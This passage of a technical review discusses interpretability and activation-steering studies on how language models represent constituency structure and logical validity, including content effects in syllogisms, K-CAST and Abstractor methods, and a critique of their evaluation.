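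GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures probably underestimate current models by a wide margin. A search of arXiv found no test of 2026 models on full trees. The closest figures are from McCurdy and colleagues, who prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for each of about 1,200 English constructions. It succeeded in roughly 94% to 97% of cases, depending on difficulty. For upper-intermediate constructions, it succeeded in 96.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B, steered by sampling with 16 candidates, did worse than GPT-5.4 at every level. This task is much easier than following a full tree, because a single construction leaves the rest of the sentence free.

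Some indirect evidence also comes from Acevedo and colleagues. For their experiments, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT write sentences that follow given sequences of parts of speech. They ended up with about 2,100 sentences of six to ten words for 96 sequences. They checked by hand that the sentences sounded natural, but do not report how often the models got the sequence wrong.

### Activation steering towards a tree

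A search of arXiv also found no work on activation steering towards a full constituency tree. There is no published result on whether this is possible.

The closest work is the main experiment of Acevedo and colleagues, who averaged the activations of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 over sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings. If such an average captures the structure the sentences share, removing it from a sentence's activations should make the sentence less similar to others with that structure. They measured similarity by whether sentences have the same nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical neighbours). Similarity was above 0.7 at every layer and fell substantially when they removed the average. Removing the average of a different structure usually had a smaller effect, but the effect was also strong in the middle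 layers.

These figures are for the activations of the last six tokens joined end to end. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged over the tokens, which discards their order, similarity was clearly lower. This suggests that steering should use a separate vector for each position instead of one fixed vector. Activations also encode the model's predictions of the next word, so adding the right average at each position might push the model towards the next part of speech. Acevedo and colleagues only removed their averages from activations and did not use them to generate text. They also found that removing the structure affected meaning more than removing the meaning affected structure, so this steering might change what a sentence is about.

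Another option would be to compute the edit separately for each word. PPLM, a method from 2020, does this in left-to-right models by changing activations along a classifier's gradient. In Li and colleagues' comparison, PPLM succeeded in mentioning a given fact in 9.9% of cases, compared with 81.2% for Diffusion-LM. They did not try it on the harder task of matching a tree, because its classifier has no information about word positions. The tetratagger would provide that information, since it gives a probability for the required tags at each word, and a program could change the activations along that probability's gradient. This would be slow, as PPLM took 60 times as long as Diffusion-LM, and the model could not repair an earlier phrase. The edits might also only raise the tagger's score, as happened with Kim and colleagues' classifiers.

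## Do language models represent whether an argument is valid?

An edit to a model's activations can make it judge arguments by their form only if those activations represent validity differently from plausibility. Models often confuse the two in their answers, as do people, who tend to accept invalid syllogisms when they believe the conclusion.

### Four kinds of argument

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this content effect in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from chains of categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world, and about 42% of the arguments are valid. The table shows an example of each combination and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B, both when it answers at once and with chain-of-thought prompting, where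 it reasons step by step before it answers. (The logic assumes that each category has at least one member.)

| Argument | Example | Answering at once | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 93.1% |
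| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0% | 100.0% |

When plausibility and validity agree, the model makes almost no mistakes. When they conflict, it gets more than a third of the arguments wrong. If $A$ is the accuracy on one kind of argument, the content-effect score is

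$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\big].$$

For Qwen2.5 32B answering immediately, the score is half the sum of 0.391 and 0.305, or 0.348. If valid and invalid arguments count equally, the score equals the share of plausible arguments that the model calls valid minus the share of implausible arguments that it calls valid. A model that judges by plausibility alone scores 1. A model that always judges validity correctly scores 0, but so does one that calls every argument valid, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

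All ten models showed a content effect when they answered immediately, from 0.063 in Qwen3 32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5 7B. With chain of thought, the effect ranged from −0.006 to 0.147, and every model's accuracy was above 89%.

### Directions for "valid" and "true"

To find out how the models represent the two properties, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They computed the difference between the mean activations for arguments that the model called valid and for those it called invalid. They computed a second difference from a separate task, between single statements that the model called true and those it called false, such as "All evergreens are pines".

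They then tried to flip each of the model's answers by subtracting the validity vector where the model had said "valid" and adding it where the model had said "invalid". They called the share of answers that flipped "steering power". In Qwen2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, steering power was near zero in early layers and close to 1 in late ones, for both validity and plausibility. They used the vectors at their original length, without tuning the steering strength.

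A high steering power includes answers that flip from right to wrong. Qwen2.5 32B was right 82% of the time, so flipping every answer would lower its accuracy to 18%.

The two vectors were also similar. In the layers where steering worked well, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the two models the study examines most closely. Adding the vector for "true" made models call arguments valid, and adding the vector for "valid" made them call statements true. Using one vector in place of the other flipped more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about half in Qwen3 4B.

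Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that models with more similar vectors had larger content effects. They fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, with similarity and prompt type as predictors and a separate baseline for each model. The coefficient for similarity was 0.557 ($p = 0.017$), so a cosine higher by 0.1 went with a content effect higher by about 0.06. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient from 0.10 to 1.01. Asking for an immediate answer instead of a chain of thought was associated with a larger increase, of 0.19.

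### An answer or an inference?

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility because they represent them in similar ways. But the researchers take their vectors from the last token, and they group the activations by the model's own answers before averaging them. The vectors may therefore represent the answer the model is about to give rather than anything about the argument.

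Adding a vector $a$ to a model's activations late in the network tends to change its answer from "invalid" to "valid" if $a \cdot (e_{\text{valid}} - e_{\text{invalid}})$ is positive, where $e_{\text{valid}}$ and $e_{\text{invalid}}$ are the output embeddings of the two words. "True" and "valid" both express approval and occur in similar contexts, so their output embeddings are probably similar, as are those of "false" and "invalid". If so, a vector that makes the model say "true" would also make it say "valid", even if the model computed validity and plausibility separately.

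In one of the study's two control tasks, the models classified a term such as "pines" as a hypernym (a broader category) or a hyponym (a narrower one) of another term. In the other, they classified requests as harmful or harmless. The cosines between the vectors from these tasks and the validity vector were only between −0.17 and 0.13. This rules out the explanation that any two vectors from two-way classification tasks look alike. It also rules out shared vocabulary, because the hypernym task used the same categories as the syllogisms.

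But "hypernym" and "harmless" don't express approval the way "valid" and "true" do. A better control would be a task such as checking spelling, where the answer is a word like "correct" but doesn't depend on logic or facts about the world. Bertolazzi and colleagues also used the control vectors only to compare directions, and did not test whether they flip judgements of validity.

Using the model's own answers as labels creates another problem. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 32B calls valid would have a plausible conclusion, compared with 33% of those it calls invalid. Subtracting the averages therefore leaves roughly a third of whatever distinguishes plausible from implausible conclusions at that point. The more biased the model, the more plausibility ends up in its validity vector. Some of the relation between similarity and content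 effect may thus come from how the vectors are made. (With the correct labels, both groups would be half plausible.)

This can't explain most of the similarity, though. With chain of thought, the two shares are 55% and 45%, so little plausibility should get mixed in. Yet across all models, the similarity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt. The content effect nearly disappeared with chain of thought, so a model can evidently have similar vectors for the two properties without confusing them. The vectors flipped answers as easily after a chain of thought, when the model had already written out its reasoning, as before one. They therefore seem more likely to represent the answer than the inference.

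### Separating the verdict from its label

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, provide a more direct test. Their arguments start from a rule like "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", followed by a fact and a conclusion. There are four forms:

| | The fact affirms it | The fact denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is about "cool" | It is cool, so it is pink. **Valid** | It is not cool, so it is not pink. **Invalid** |
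| The fact is about "pink" | It is pink, so it is cool. **Invalid** | It is not pink, so it is not cool. **Valid** |

Neither the row nor the column predicts validity by itself, so a model has to combine them. The content doesn't help, because a pink desk is no more plausible than a blue one. Qwen3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, and were right 99% of the time.

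Kean and Boix-Adsera then looked for the smallest set of directions that the model needs for this task. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ directions at right angles, each of length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation over ordinary text, they replaced every token's activation at one layer with

$$h' = \mu + UU^{\top}(h - \mu).$$

This keeps only the part of the activation that lies along the $k$ directions. They trained $U$ so that the edit would not change the model's answers. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Averaged over the two models, accuracy stayed at 99%, and was 96% for new wordings of the rule and for made-up words. When they removed only these directions, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

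Several other tasks also had "1" and "2" as answers, including questions about general knowledge. Removing the directions found in the middle layers barely changed performance on those questions, so these directions don't just represent the choice between "1" and "2". The directions found in the last layer tested in Qwen do just represent that choice. Removing them reduced accuracy on the knowledge questions to 0% when the answers were labeled "1" and "2", but had no effect when the same answers were labeled "A" and "B".

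A middle-layer edit can therefore affect the model's verdict while it is still separate from the answer's label, whereas a late edit may change only the label. Removing the directions also hurt performance on a multi-step deduction task in which "1" stood for "true" and "2" for "false". It is less clear whether the directions serve deduction in general or any judgement that a statement holds. Testing arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions would help distinguish these possibilities.

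The experiment also doesn't show where the model draws the inference. Qwen's activations at layer 22 form separate groups for valid and invalid arguments, so the model has already done much of the inference by that layer. Gemma's activations form groups that match the four argument forms.

### A circuit that completes syllogisms

For an earlier stage of the process, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019, continues the following text:

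> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The correct continuation is "C". The main competitor is "B", because the text has already said "all A are B".

They first replaced the second "B" with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises. Then they copied the activations of one component at a time from the intact argument into the broken one, and measured how much of the model's preference for "C" over "B" came back. This revealed three stages:

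1. Early layers favour "B", because they tend to repeat the first premise.
2. Several attention heads detect that "B" occurs twice. Another head, in layer 11, takes this information to the position of "C" in the second premise and writes a signal there that lowers the score of "B".
3. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where "C" now wins.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas tested whether these heads are responsible by replacing their outputs with averages, and then by replacing the outputs of all the other heads instead. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient, and this also held for other valid forms of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. When real words replaced the letters, the model still needed the circuit, but additional heads that encode knowledge about the world affected the result. Models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families had similar patterns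 of suppression, though the heads' contributions were more complex in larger models.

This mechanism draws a conclusion from two premises regardless of what the terms mean. It works by suppressing a repeated term, which gives the right answer in arguments of this kind without representing whether the argument is valid. A model may therefore draw valid conclusions without using a direction for "valid", and steering along such a direction may not affect the heads that produce those conclusions.

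The important signal in the circuit also passes from the second "B" to "C" and only then to the end of the text. A fixed vector added at the last token takes effect after most of this transfer has happened.

### Logical form as movement

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the logical form of longer arguments in how activations change from one step to the next. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps and express them in 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in four languages. A model then read each argument, and they averaged its last-layer activations over the tokens of each step. This gave one point per step, so each argument formed a path through the space of activations.

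Suppose one argument passes through the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and another through $(5,5)$, $(6,5)$ and $(6,6)$. The two arguments have different positions but the same moves between steps, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues call velocity. They define curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, so both paths have a curvature of about 1.41.

The table shows average similarities for Llama 3 8B between arguments that share a skeleton, a topic or a language. Similarity is the cosine for position and velocity, and the correlation for curvature.

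| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Velocity | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Curvature | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The positions of a model's internal representations mostly reflect the language of the argument. Logic has the largest effect on their velocity and curvature. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found similar results in the five Qwen models they studied. When they shuffled the steps of the arguments given to Qwen3 0.6B, the similarity in curvature between arguments with the same logic fell from 0.53 to 0.02.

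Zhou, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have internalised logic beyond surface form. That seems too strong, because arguments with the same logical structure also share a pattern of wording, such as a conditional in one step, a negation in the next and a "therefore" at the end. This pattern stays the same when the topic changes and is largely preserved in translation. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the logic and the pattern, so it can't separate their effects. A stronger test would change only one word in a proof so that a step no longer follows. The paper also does not relate the geometry to whether a model answers correctly.

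If the result holds up, it is a problem for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every step. This moves the whole path but leaves its velocity and curvature unchanged, at least at the layer of the edit, just as it leaves the distances between words in a parse tree unchanged.

### Correct verdicts behind constant answers

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used the English arguments from this collection to ask models directly whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises, "YES" or "NO". In half of the 1,200 cases, a single change in meaning, such as an added negation or a swap of two names, made the conclusion wrong.

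Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" every time, so it was right in 50% of cases. But a probe on its activations separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right conclusion above a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was low in the first layers and reached 0.96 by layer 16.

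Most of that information even reached the output. If $c$ is the context vector, the model's choice depends on the margin

$$m = c \cdot (e_{\text{YES}} - e_{\text{NO}}).$$

The margin was positive in all 1,200 cases but usually larger for right conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Subtracting about 2.93 from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they lowered the margins by a similar amount.

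Villuri and colleagues did not steer the model, but adding a fixed vector to the context vector could make this correction. Steering could therefore raise accuracy by 31 percentage points without improving any inference. An accuracy gain from a fixed vector is weak evidence of better reasoning unless the study compares it with the gain from simply shifting the model's preference toward one answer.

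The probe partly detects plausibility. With the premises removed, it still had an AUC of 0.82, because many of the wrong conclusions sound odd by themselves. The cleanest cases are wrong conclusions that contain the same words as the right one in different roles, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For these, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so even this small model evidently computes something about whether a conclusion follows from the particular premises it is given.

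In Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.99 and the margin's was 0.98, so the probe detected almost nothing that the margin missed. But the link between a model's verdict and its label can also fail in other ways. Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3 4B answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03, which means the model separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but swapped their letters.

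Qwen3.5 9B, a newer and larger model, also gives nearly constant answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model said "yes" to nearly every question about short chains of relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Probes recovered the right answer with an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00, but they did less well on more complex problems.

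### Steering against the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the content effect by steering. They averaged the activations over all the validity questions, whatever the answer, and subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions. The resulting vector should move the model towards judging arguments and away from judging facts. They added it during the validity task with a steering strength of 1.5, at the layer that gave the best results for each model.

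Overall accuracy in this study is the mean of the accuracies on the four kinds of argument. Adding half the content-effect score to it therefore gives the accuracy on arguments where plausibility and validity agree, and subtracting half gives the accuracy where they conflict.

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Content effect | Where they agree | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Answering at once | 81.62% | 0.348 | 99% | 64% |
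| Qwen2.5 32B | Steered | 82.21% | 0.072 | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chain of thought | 94.60% | 0.096 | 99% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | Answering at once | 86.54% | 0.213 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | Steered | 96.70% | 0.043 | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3 14B | Chain of thought | 98.47% | 0.017 | 99% | 98% |

In Qwen2.5 32B, steering removed most of the bias but barely reduced the number of errors, because the model got more of the conflicting arguments right but also more of the easy ones wrong. Chain of thought improved accuracy on the conflicting arguments much more than steering did, without lowering it on the easy ones, but it requires the model to write more text.

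Qwen3 14B's steered accuracy of 96.70% looks much better, but there is some doubt about the number. The main results give the same accuracy for this model with chain of thought, while the appendix gives 98.47%. The appendix is probably right, because its figures agree with one another, whereas the four accuracies in the main results imply a content effect of 0.018 and the reported score is 0.014. One of the two 96.70% figures may be a copying error, or the match may be a coincidence. The appendix shows the steered results only as graphs, and the 2025 version of the paper lists the steered 96.70% in a table without breaking it down by kind of argument.

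If the number is correct, a shift in the margin might explain part of the gain. Before steering, Qwen3 14B accepted only 61% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but was more than 90% accurate on each of the other three kinds of argument. Making "valid" somewhat more likely for all arguments could therefore correct many of the wrong rejections while adding few new errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not report how often the steered model said "valid", or how much a simple shift would have improved accuracy.

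The steering vector is the same for every argument, so it cannot contain information about which ones are valid. At best, it makes the model's answer depend more on a validity judgment the model has already computed. K-CAST, a method by Valentino and colleagues, instead adapts the steering to the current activation.

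## Can steering make a model judge arguments by their form?

Valentino, Kim and colleagues developed K-CAST after experimenting with a fixed vector. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025; published at AAAI 2026), they first tried to remove the content effect with the same edit for every argument, then with edits that depend on the argument. They created about 16,000 arguments by filling standard syllogistic forms with nouns from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that apples are a kind of fruit. They used 2,400 of these arguments to compute the vectors and 2,400 to test them.

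### One vector for every argument

For each of eight models, Valentino and colleagues averaged the activations for arguments the model had judged correctly and subtracted the average for those it had judged wrongly. Bertolazzi and colleagues had compared two tasks to make their debiasing vector. Valentino and colleagues added the difference at the last token of the prompt, in the third quarter of the layers, where probes detected validity best. The table shows the best result for each model among strengths from −3 to 3.

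| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Content effect, unsteered | Content effect, steered | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17% | 73.56% | 44.04 | 6.35 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79% | 77.79% | 17.50 | 17.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27% | 85.10% | 30.77 | 14.04 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27% | 74.13% | 32.43 | 20.83 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00% | 83.27% | 8.46 | 1.92 | 0.6 |
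| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.67% | 77.79% | 14.42 | 12.88 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.29% | 85.29% | 7.12 | 7.12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.85% | 89.90% | 5.39 | 0.96 | −1.5 |

Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 15 in the smallest Llama, which started not far above chance. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the other models, and the two 3B models were most accurate without steering.

Valentino and colleagues tried the steering strengths on the test arguments and mention no separate validation set, so these results are best cases. Choosing the best strength this way could account for a gain of one point, but it matters little for the large gains, because an accuracy near 80% on 2,400 arguments has a standard error of only about 0.8 points.

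A bigger problem is that they chose the steering strength with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. This ratio grows without limit as the content effect approaches zero. By this measure Gemma 2 9B improved by 332%, although it made more mistakes than before. When the prompt included four worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 40.58% of the time, and steering at the chosen strength lowered this to 30.67%.

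Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B did best when Valentino and colleagues subtracted the vector, which should hurt accuracy if the vector points from mistakes towards correct answers. Subtracting it generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and adding it improved accuracy on invalid ones, so the vector seems mostly to push the model towards one of the two answers. This may be because each average depends on which arguments the model gets wrong. If a model rejects too many valid arguments, its "wrong" average comes mainly from valid arguments. Subtracting that average from the "right" one then leaves a difference between invalid and valid arguments as well as between right and wrong answers.

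A push towards one answer can raise accuracy if a model gives the other answer too often, as with the margins that Villuri and colleagues measured. It can also lower the content effect as this study defines it. Unlike the score of Bertolazzi and colleagues, this study's score averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Suppose a model ignores plausibility but says "valid" too often, so it is right on 95% of valid arguments and 55% of invalid ones. The first difference is 0 points and the second is 40, which gives a content effect of 20. Shifting its answers until it is right on 75% of both kinds would reduce the score to 0 without changing accuracy, even though the model had no plausibility bias to begin with.

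As a side effect, the fixed vector raised perplexity on ordinary English text by 2% in Llama 3.2 1B, 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and 9% in Gemma 2 9B (12% in Chinese). Valentino and colleagues also tried the vectors on two other reasoning tasks, and the results are weak evidence of a general skill at following form. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in the Llama model and from 53.6% to 56.4% in the Qwen model, both close to guessing, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether models can tell strict entailment from what people would reasonably infer, no model improved and Gemma lost 6 points.

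### Letting the argument set the sign

If a negative steering strength helps with valid arguments and a positive one helps with invalid arguments, choosing the sign for each argument could help with both. The same study does this by adapting CAST (conditional activation steering), which Lee and colleagues developed to switch steering on for some inputs and off for others. The adapted version averages the activations of valid training arguments and, separately, those of invalid ones. It then sets the sign according to which average the new argument's activation resembles more.

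K-CAST replaces the averages with individual examples:

1. Run the model on the training arguments and store each activation with its correct label, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid.
2. Run the model on a new argument and record its activation $h$.
3. Find the $k$ stored activations most similar to $h$, by cosine.
4. Let $\hat y$ be the label that most of these neighbours have.
5. Use $\hat y$ to set the sign of the edit:

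$$h' = h - \hat y\,\alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the same vector as before. If two of the three nearest neighbours are valid, then $\hat y = +1$ and K-CAST subtracts $\alpha v$, which favours the answer "valid".

Classifying an argument by its nearest neighbours can work even when the averages for valid and invalid arguments point in the same direction. Suppose one valid form of argument produces activations near $(1, 0)$, another valid form produces activations near $(0, 1)$, and an invalid form produces activations near $(1, 1)$. The average of the two valid forms is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has the same direction as the invalid form, so cosine similarity to the averages can't separate valid arguments from invalid ones. Each activation's nearest neighbours still have the right label. Real activations can have a layout of this kind. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's study, Gemma's activations formed one group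 for each argument form.

Valentino and colleagues report results for the two models that fixed steering had not helped:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsteered | 77.79% | 17.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.04% | 15.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.60% | 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Unsteered | 85.29% | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAST | 85.86% | 4.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.28% | 5.19 |

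The headline gain of 15 points comes from a single model. In the Qwen model, K-CAST slightly lowered the content effect and did not change accuracy. The tests of side effects and transfer used only the fixed vector, not K-CAST. Cho and Kweon (2026) tried a similar method in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*. It failed on a task about fallacies and worked on syllogisms only under narrow conditions.

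### How much of the answer comes from the neighbours?

K-CAST first classifies an argument as valid or invalid, using examples with the correct labels, and then pushes the model to answer accordingly. It is fair to ask what the model still contributes. Let $m$ be the unsteered model's margin in favour of "valid", and suppose that the edit shifts it by a roughly constant amount $s$. The steered margin is

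$$m' = m + \hat y\,s.$$

This is a weighted vote between two classifiers, the model itself and the neighbours. If a valid argument has a margin of −0.8 and $s$ is 1, a correct vote by the neighbours changes the margin to 0.2 and the answer to "valid". If $s$ is larger than the absolute value of every margin the model produces, the neighbours determine every answer, so the steered model gives the same answers as the neighbour classifier used alone and has the same accuracy.

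Valentino and colleagues do not compare K-CAST with such a line of code, which would be the obvious baseline. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how it would do. Maraia and colleagues trained a different kind of classifier on the activations of three somewhat larger models, and it recognised valid English syllogisms with about 95% accuracy, higher than the 92.60% K-CAST reached in Llama 3.2 3B.

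K-CAST finds neighbours using the model's own activations, so those activations must contain information about validity in some form. If the model has determined that an argument is valid but plausibility interferes with its answer, then reading out the verdict and enforcing it is a reasonable fix. But the classifier may be partly determining validity itself. The validity of a syllogism depends only on its quantifiers and negations ("all", "some", "no") and the order of its terms. An activation could record these without the model ever having combined them into a verdict. The neighbours would then be stored arguments of the same form, and their labels would supply the verdict. Testing K-CAST on forms left out of the stored examples could rule this out, but in the published test, training and test arguments came from the same collection of forms.

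The labels also rest on the assumption that every category has members, which the prompts don't state. One of the study's arguments is valid only under this assumption: "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." Modern logic doesn't make the assumption, so a model that applies modern logic would be marked wrong on this argument. Any method that learns from the labels can pick up the assumption, so some of its improvement may come from that rather than from making the model rely less on plausibility.

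Nearest neighbours can also control steering without providing the answer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses them only to decide whether to steer. Adding this switch to four methods for making Llama 3.1 8B more truthful kept accuracy on school mathematics between 47.3% and 49.5%, close to the unsteered 48.7%. The switch lowered scores on the measure of truthfulness by 1.8 to 4.5 points, but all four methods still beat the unsteered model. K-CAST has no such switch and always uses the neighbours to choose one sign or the other, even for factual questions that have nothing to do with validity.

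### Steering towards the version with letters

A syllogism about A, B and C has no plausible or implausible content. In work from February 2026, Maraia and colleagues therefore tried to make a model's activations for an argument in words match those it would have for the same argument in letters. They used small neural networks called Abstractors, one for each of five or six middle layers.

The training data were 2,780 English syllogisms, each paired with a version that replaces its terms with letters. An Abstractor receives the activation at the last token of the version in words and predicts an activation for the version in letters. Training rewards predictions that match the target in direction and length, and penalises those that resemble the activation of an argument with the opposite validity.

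Using the Abstractors takes two passes through the model. In the first, the model reads the argument without steering, and each Abstractor computes its prediction $\hat a$ from the last token. In the second, the model reads the argument again while the method blends the prediction into the activation $h_t$ of every token $t$:

$$h_t' = (1 - \alpha_t)\,h_t + \alpha_t\,\hat a.$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 at the first token of the argument to its maximum at the last. Maraia and colleagues chose the maximum on English validation data, and the best value was usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike a fixed vector, this edit depends on the argument and can change the activation in any direction.

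They report a score that multiplies accuracy by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between easy arguments, where plausibility and validity agree, and hard ones, where they conflict. A model that is right on 95% of easy arguments and 65% of hard ones has an accuracy of 80% and a score of 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. The last two columns of the table compare accuracy on the letter versions with steered accuracy on the arguments in words, which follows from a ratio they report.

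| Model | Score, unsteered | Score, steered | Accuracy with letters, unsteered | Accuracy with words, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 96.1% | 85% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 95.4% | 83% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8% | 98.0% | 84% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9% | 97.6% | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3% | 97.8% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4% | 97.0% | 94% | 98% |

These results are much better than those from fixed steering, and they hold for all six models. If the Abstractors only gave a model the activations it has when it reads letters, the model should do about as well as it does with letters. Strangely, the last two columns show that every model did better than that, most by 8 points or more.

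Maraia and colleagues suggest that the Abstractors reduce noise, but the choice of training targets offers a simpler explanation. If a model judges the letter version of an argument wrongly, the training target is instead the activation of another argument in letters that has the same validity and that the model judges correctly, preferably one of the same form. Choosing this replacement also requires the validity labels. Qwen2.5 7B gets 17% of the letter versions wrong, so about one target in six comes from a different argument. In those cases the Abstractor learns to produce an activation that leads to the correct verdict, which the model would not have reached on its own even with letters.

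Maraia and colleagues also trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the correct label to choose between them. Accuracy was then close to 100% in English and the six other high-resource languages they tested. They take this to mean that the transformation itself works and that the remaining difficulty is telling valid arguments from invalid ones. That is true, but telling them apart is the whole task. The experiment shows that Abstractors can make a model give either verdict when the correct label is supplied, but a single Abstractor for both kinds must also determine which verdict to produce.

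Abstraction may still contribute. The unsteered models showed almost no content effect on arguments written with letters, so moving towards the activations for those arguments should remove some bias even without labels. Training the Abstractors only on the matching letter versions, including those the model gets wrong, could show how much. The steered model's accuracy should then approach, but not exceed, the unsteered model's accuracy with letters.

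The results in other languages suggest that the Abstractors learned more than English phrasing. Without further training, they raised the average score from 47.8% to 85.6% in French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0% to 68.4% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. When the validity classifier was trained on English, its performance dropped mildly in the first group and severely in the second. If an Abstractor works partly as a classifier, the two should show this same pattern.

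Maraia and colleagues also compared steering with fine-tuning on a third of the data, for three models. Fine-tuning scored higher in Qwen2.5 7B (98.6% against 95.0%), slightly higher in Gemma 2 9B, and lower in Mistral 7B (88.1% against 94.8%). The five Abstractors for Mistral 7B have about 47 million weights in total, more than three times as many as the fine-tuning method adjusts. Their practical advantage is that one can switch them off, which is useful because steering lowered accuracy more on factual questions than on questions about logic and algebra. At the best steering strengths, perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most 5%.

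Chain of thought did poorly in this study, scoring 81.7% for Qwen, 69.9% for Gemma and 34.3% for Mistral. Bertolazzi and colleagues had found that it removed most of the content effect. The two studies used different models, and the prompt in this one told the models to finish within a few sentences, which may have cut the reasoning short. The prompt also didn't state that every category has members, a convention that the other two methods could learn from thousands of examples.

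### SemEval-2026 Task 11

A competition with the same goal lets us compare steering with other approaches. SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing, and Task 11 of the 2026 edition asked for systems that judge syllogisms regardless of plausibility. It had four parts: English, English with irrelevant premises added, twelve languages, and twelve languages with irrelevant premises. Participants received 960 labelled English arguments for training. The wording is more varied than in the steering studies, with sentences like "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals."

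Several teams solved the English part completely. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model for classifying text, on about 23,500 arguments, most of which they had generated by rule. The model got every English test argument right, even when trained without the extra terms they had designed to reduce bias. With those terms and more data, their systems also got perfect scores on the second and third parts, and 89% accuracy on the fourth.

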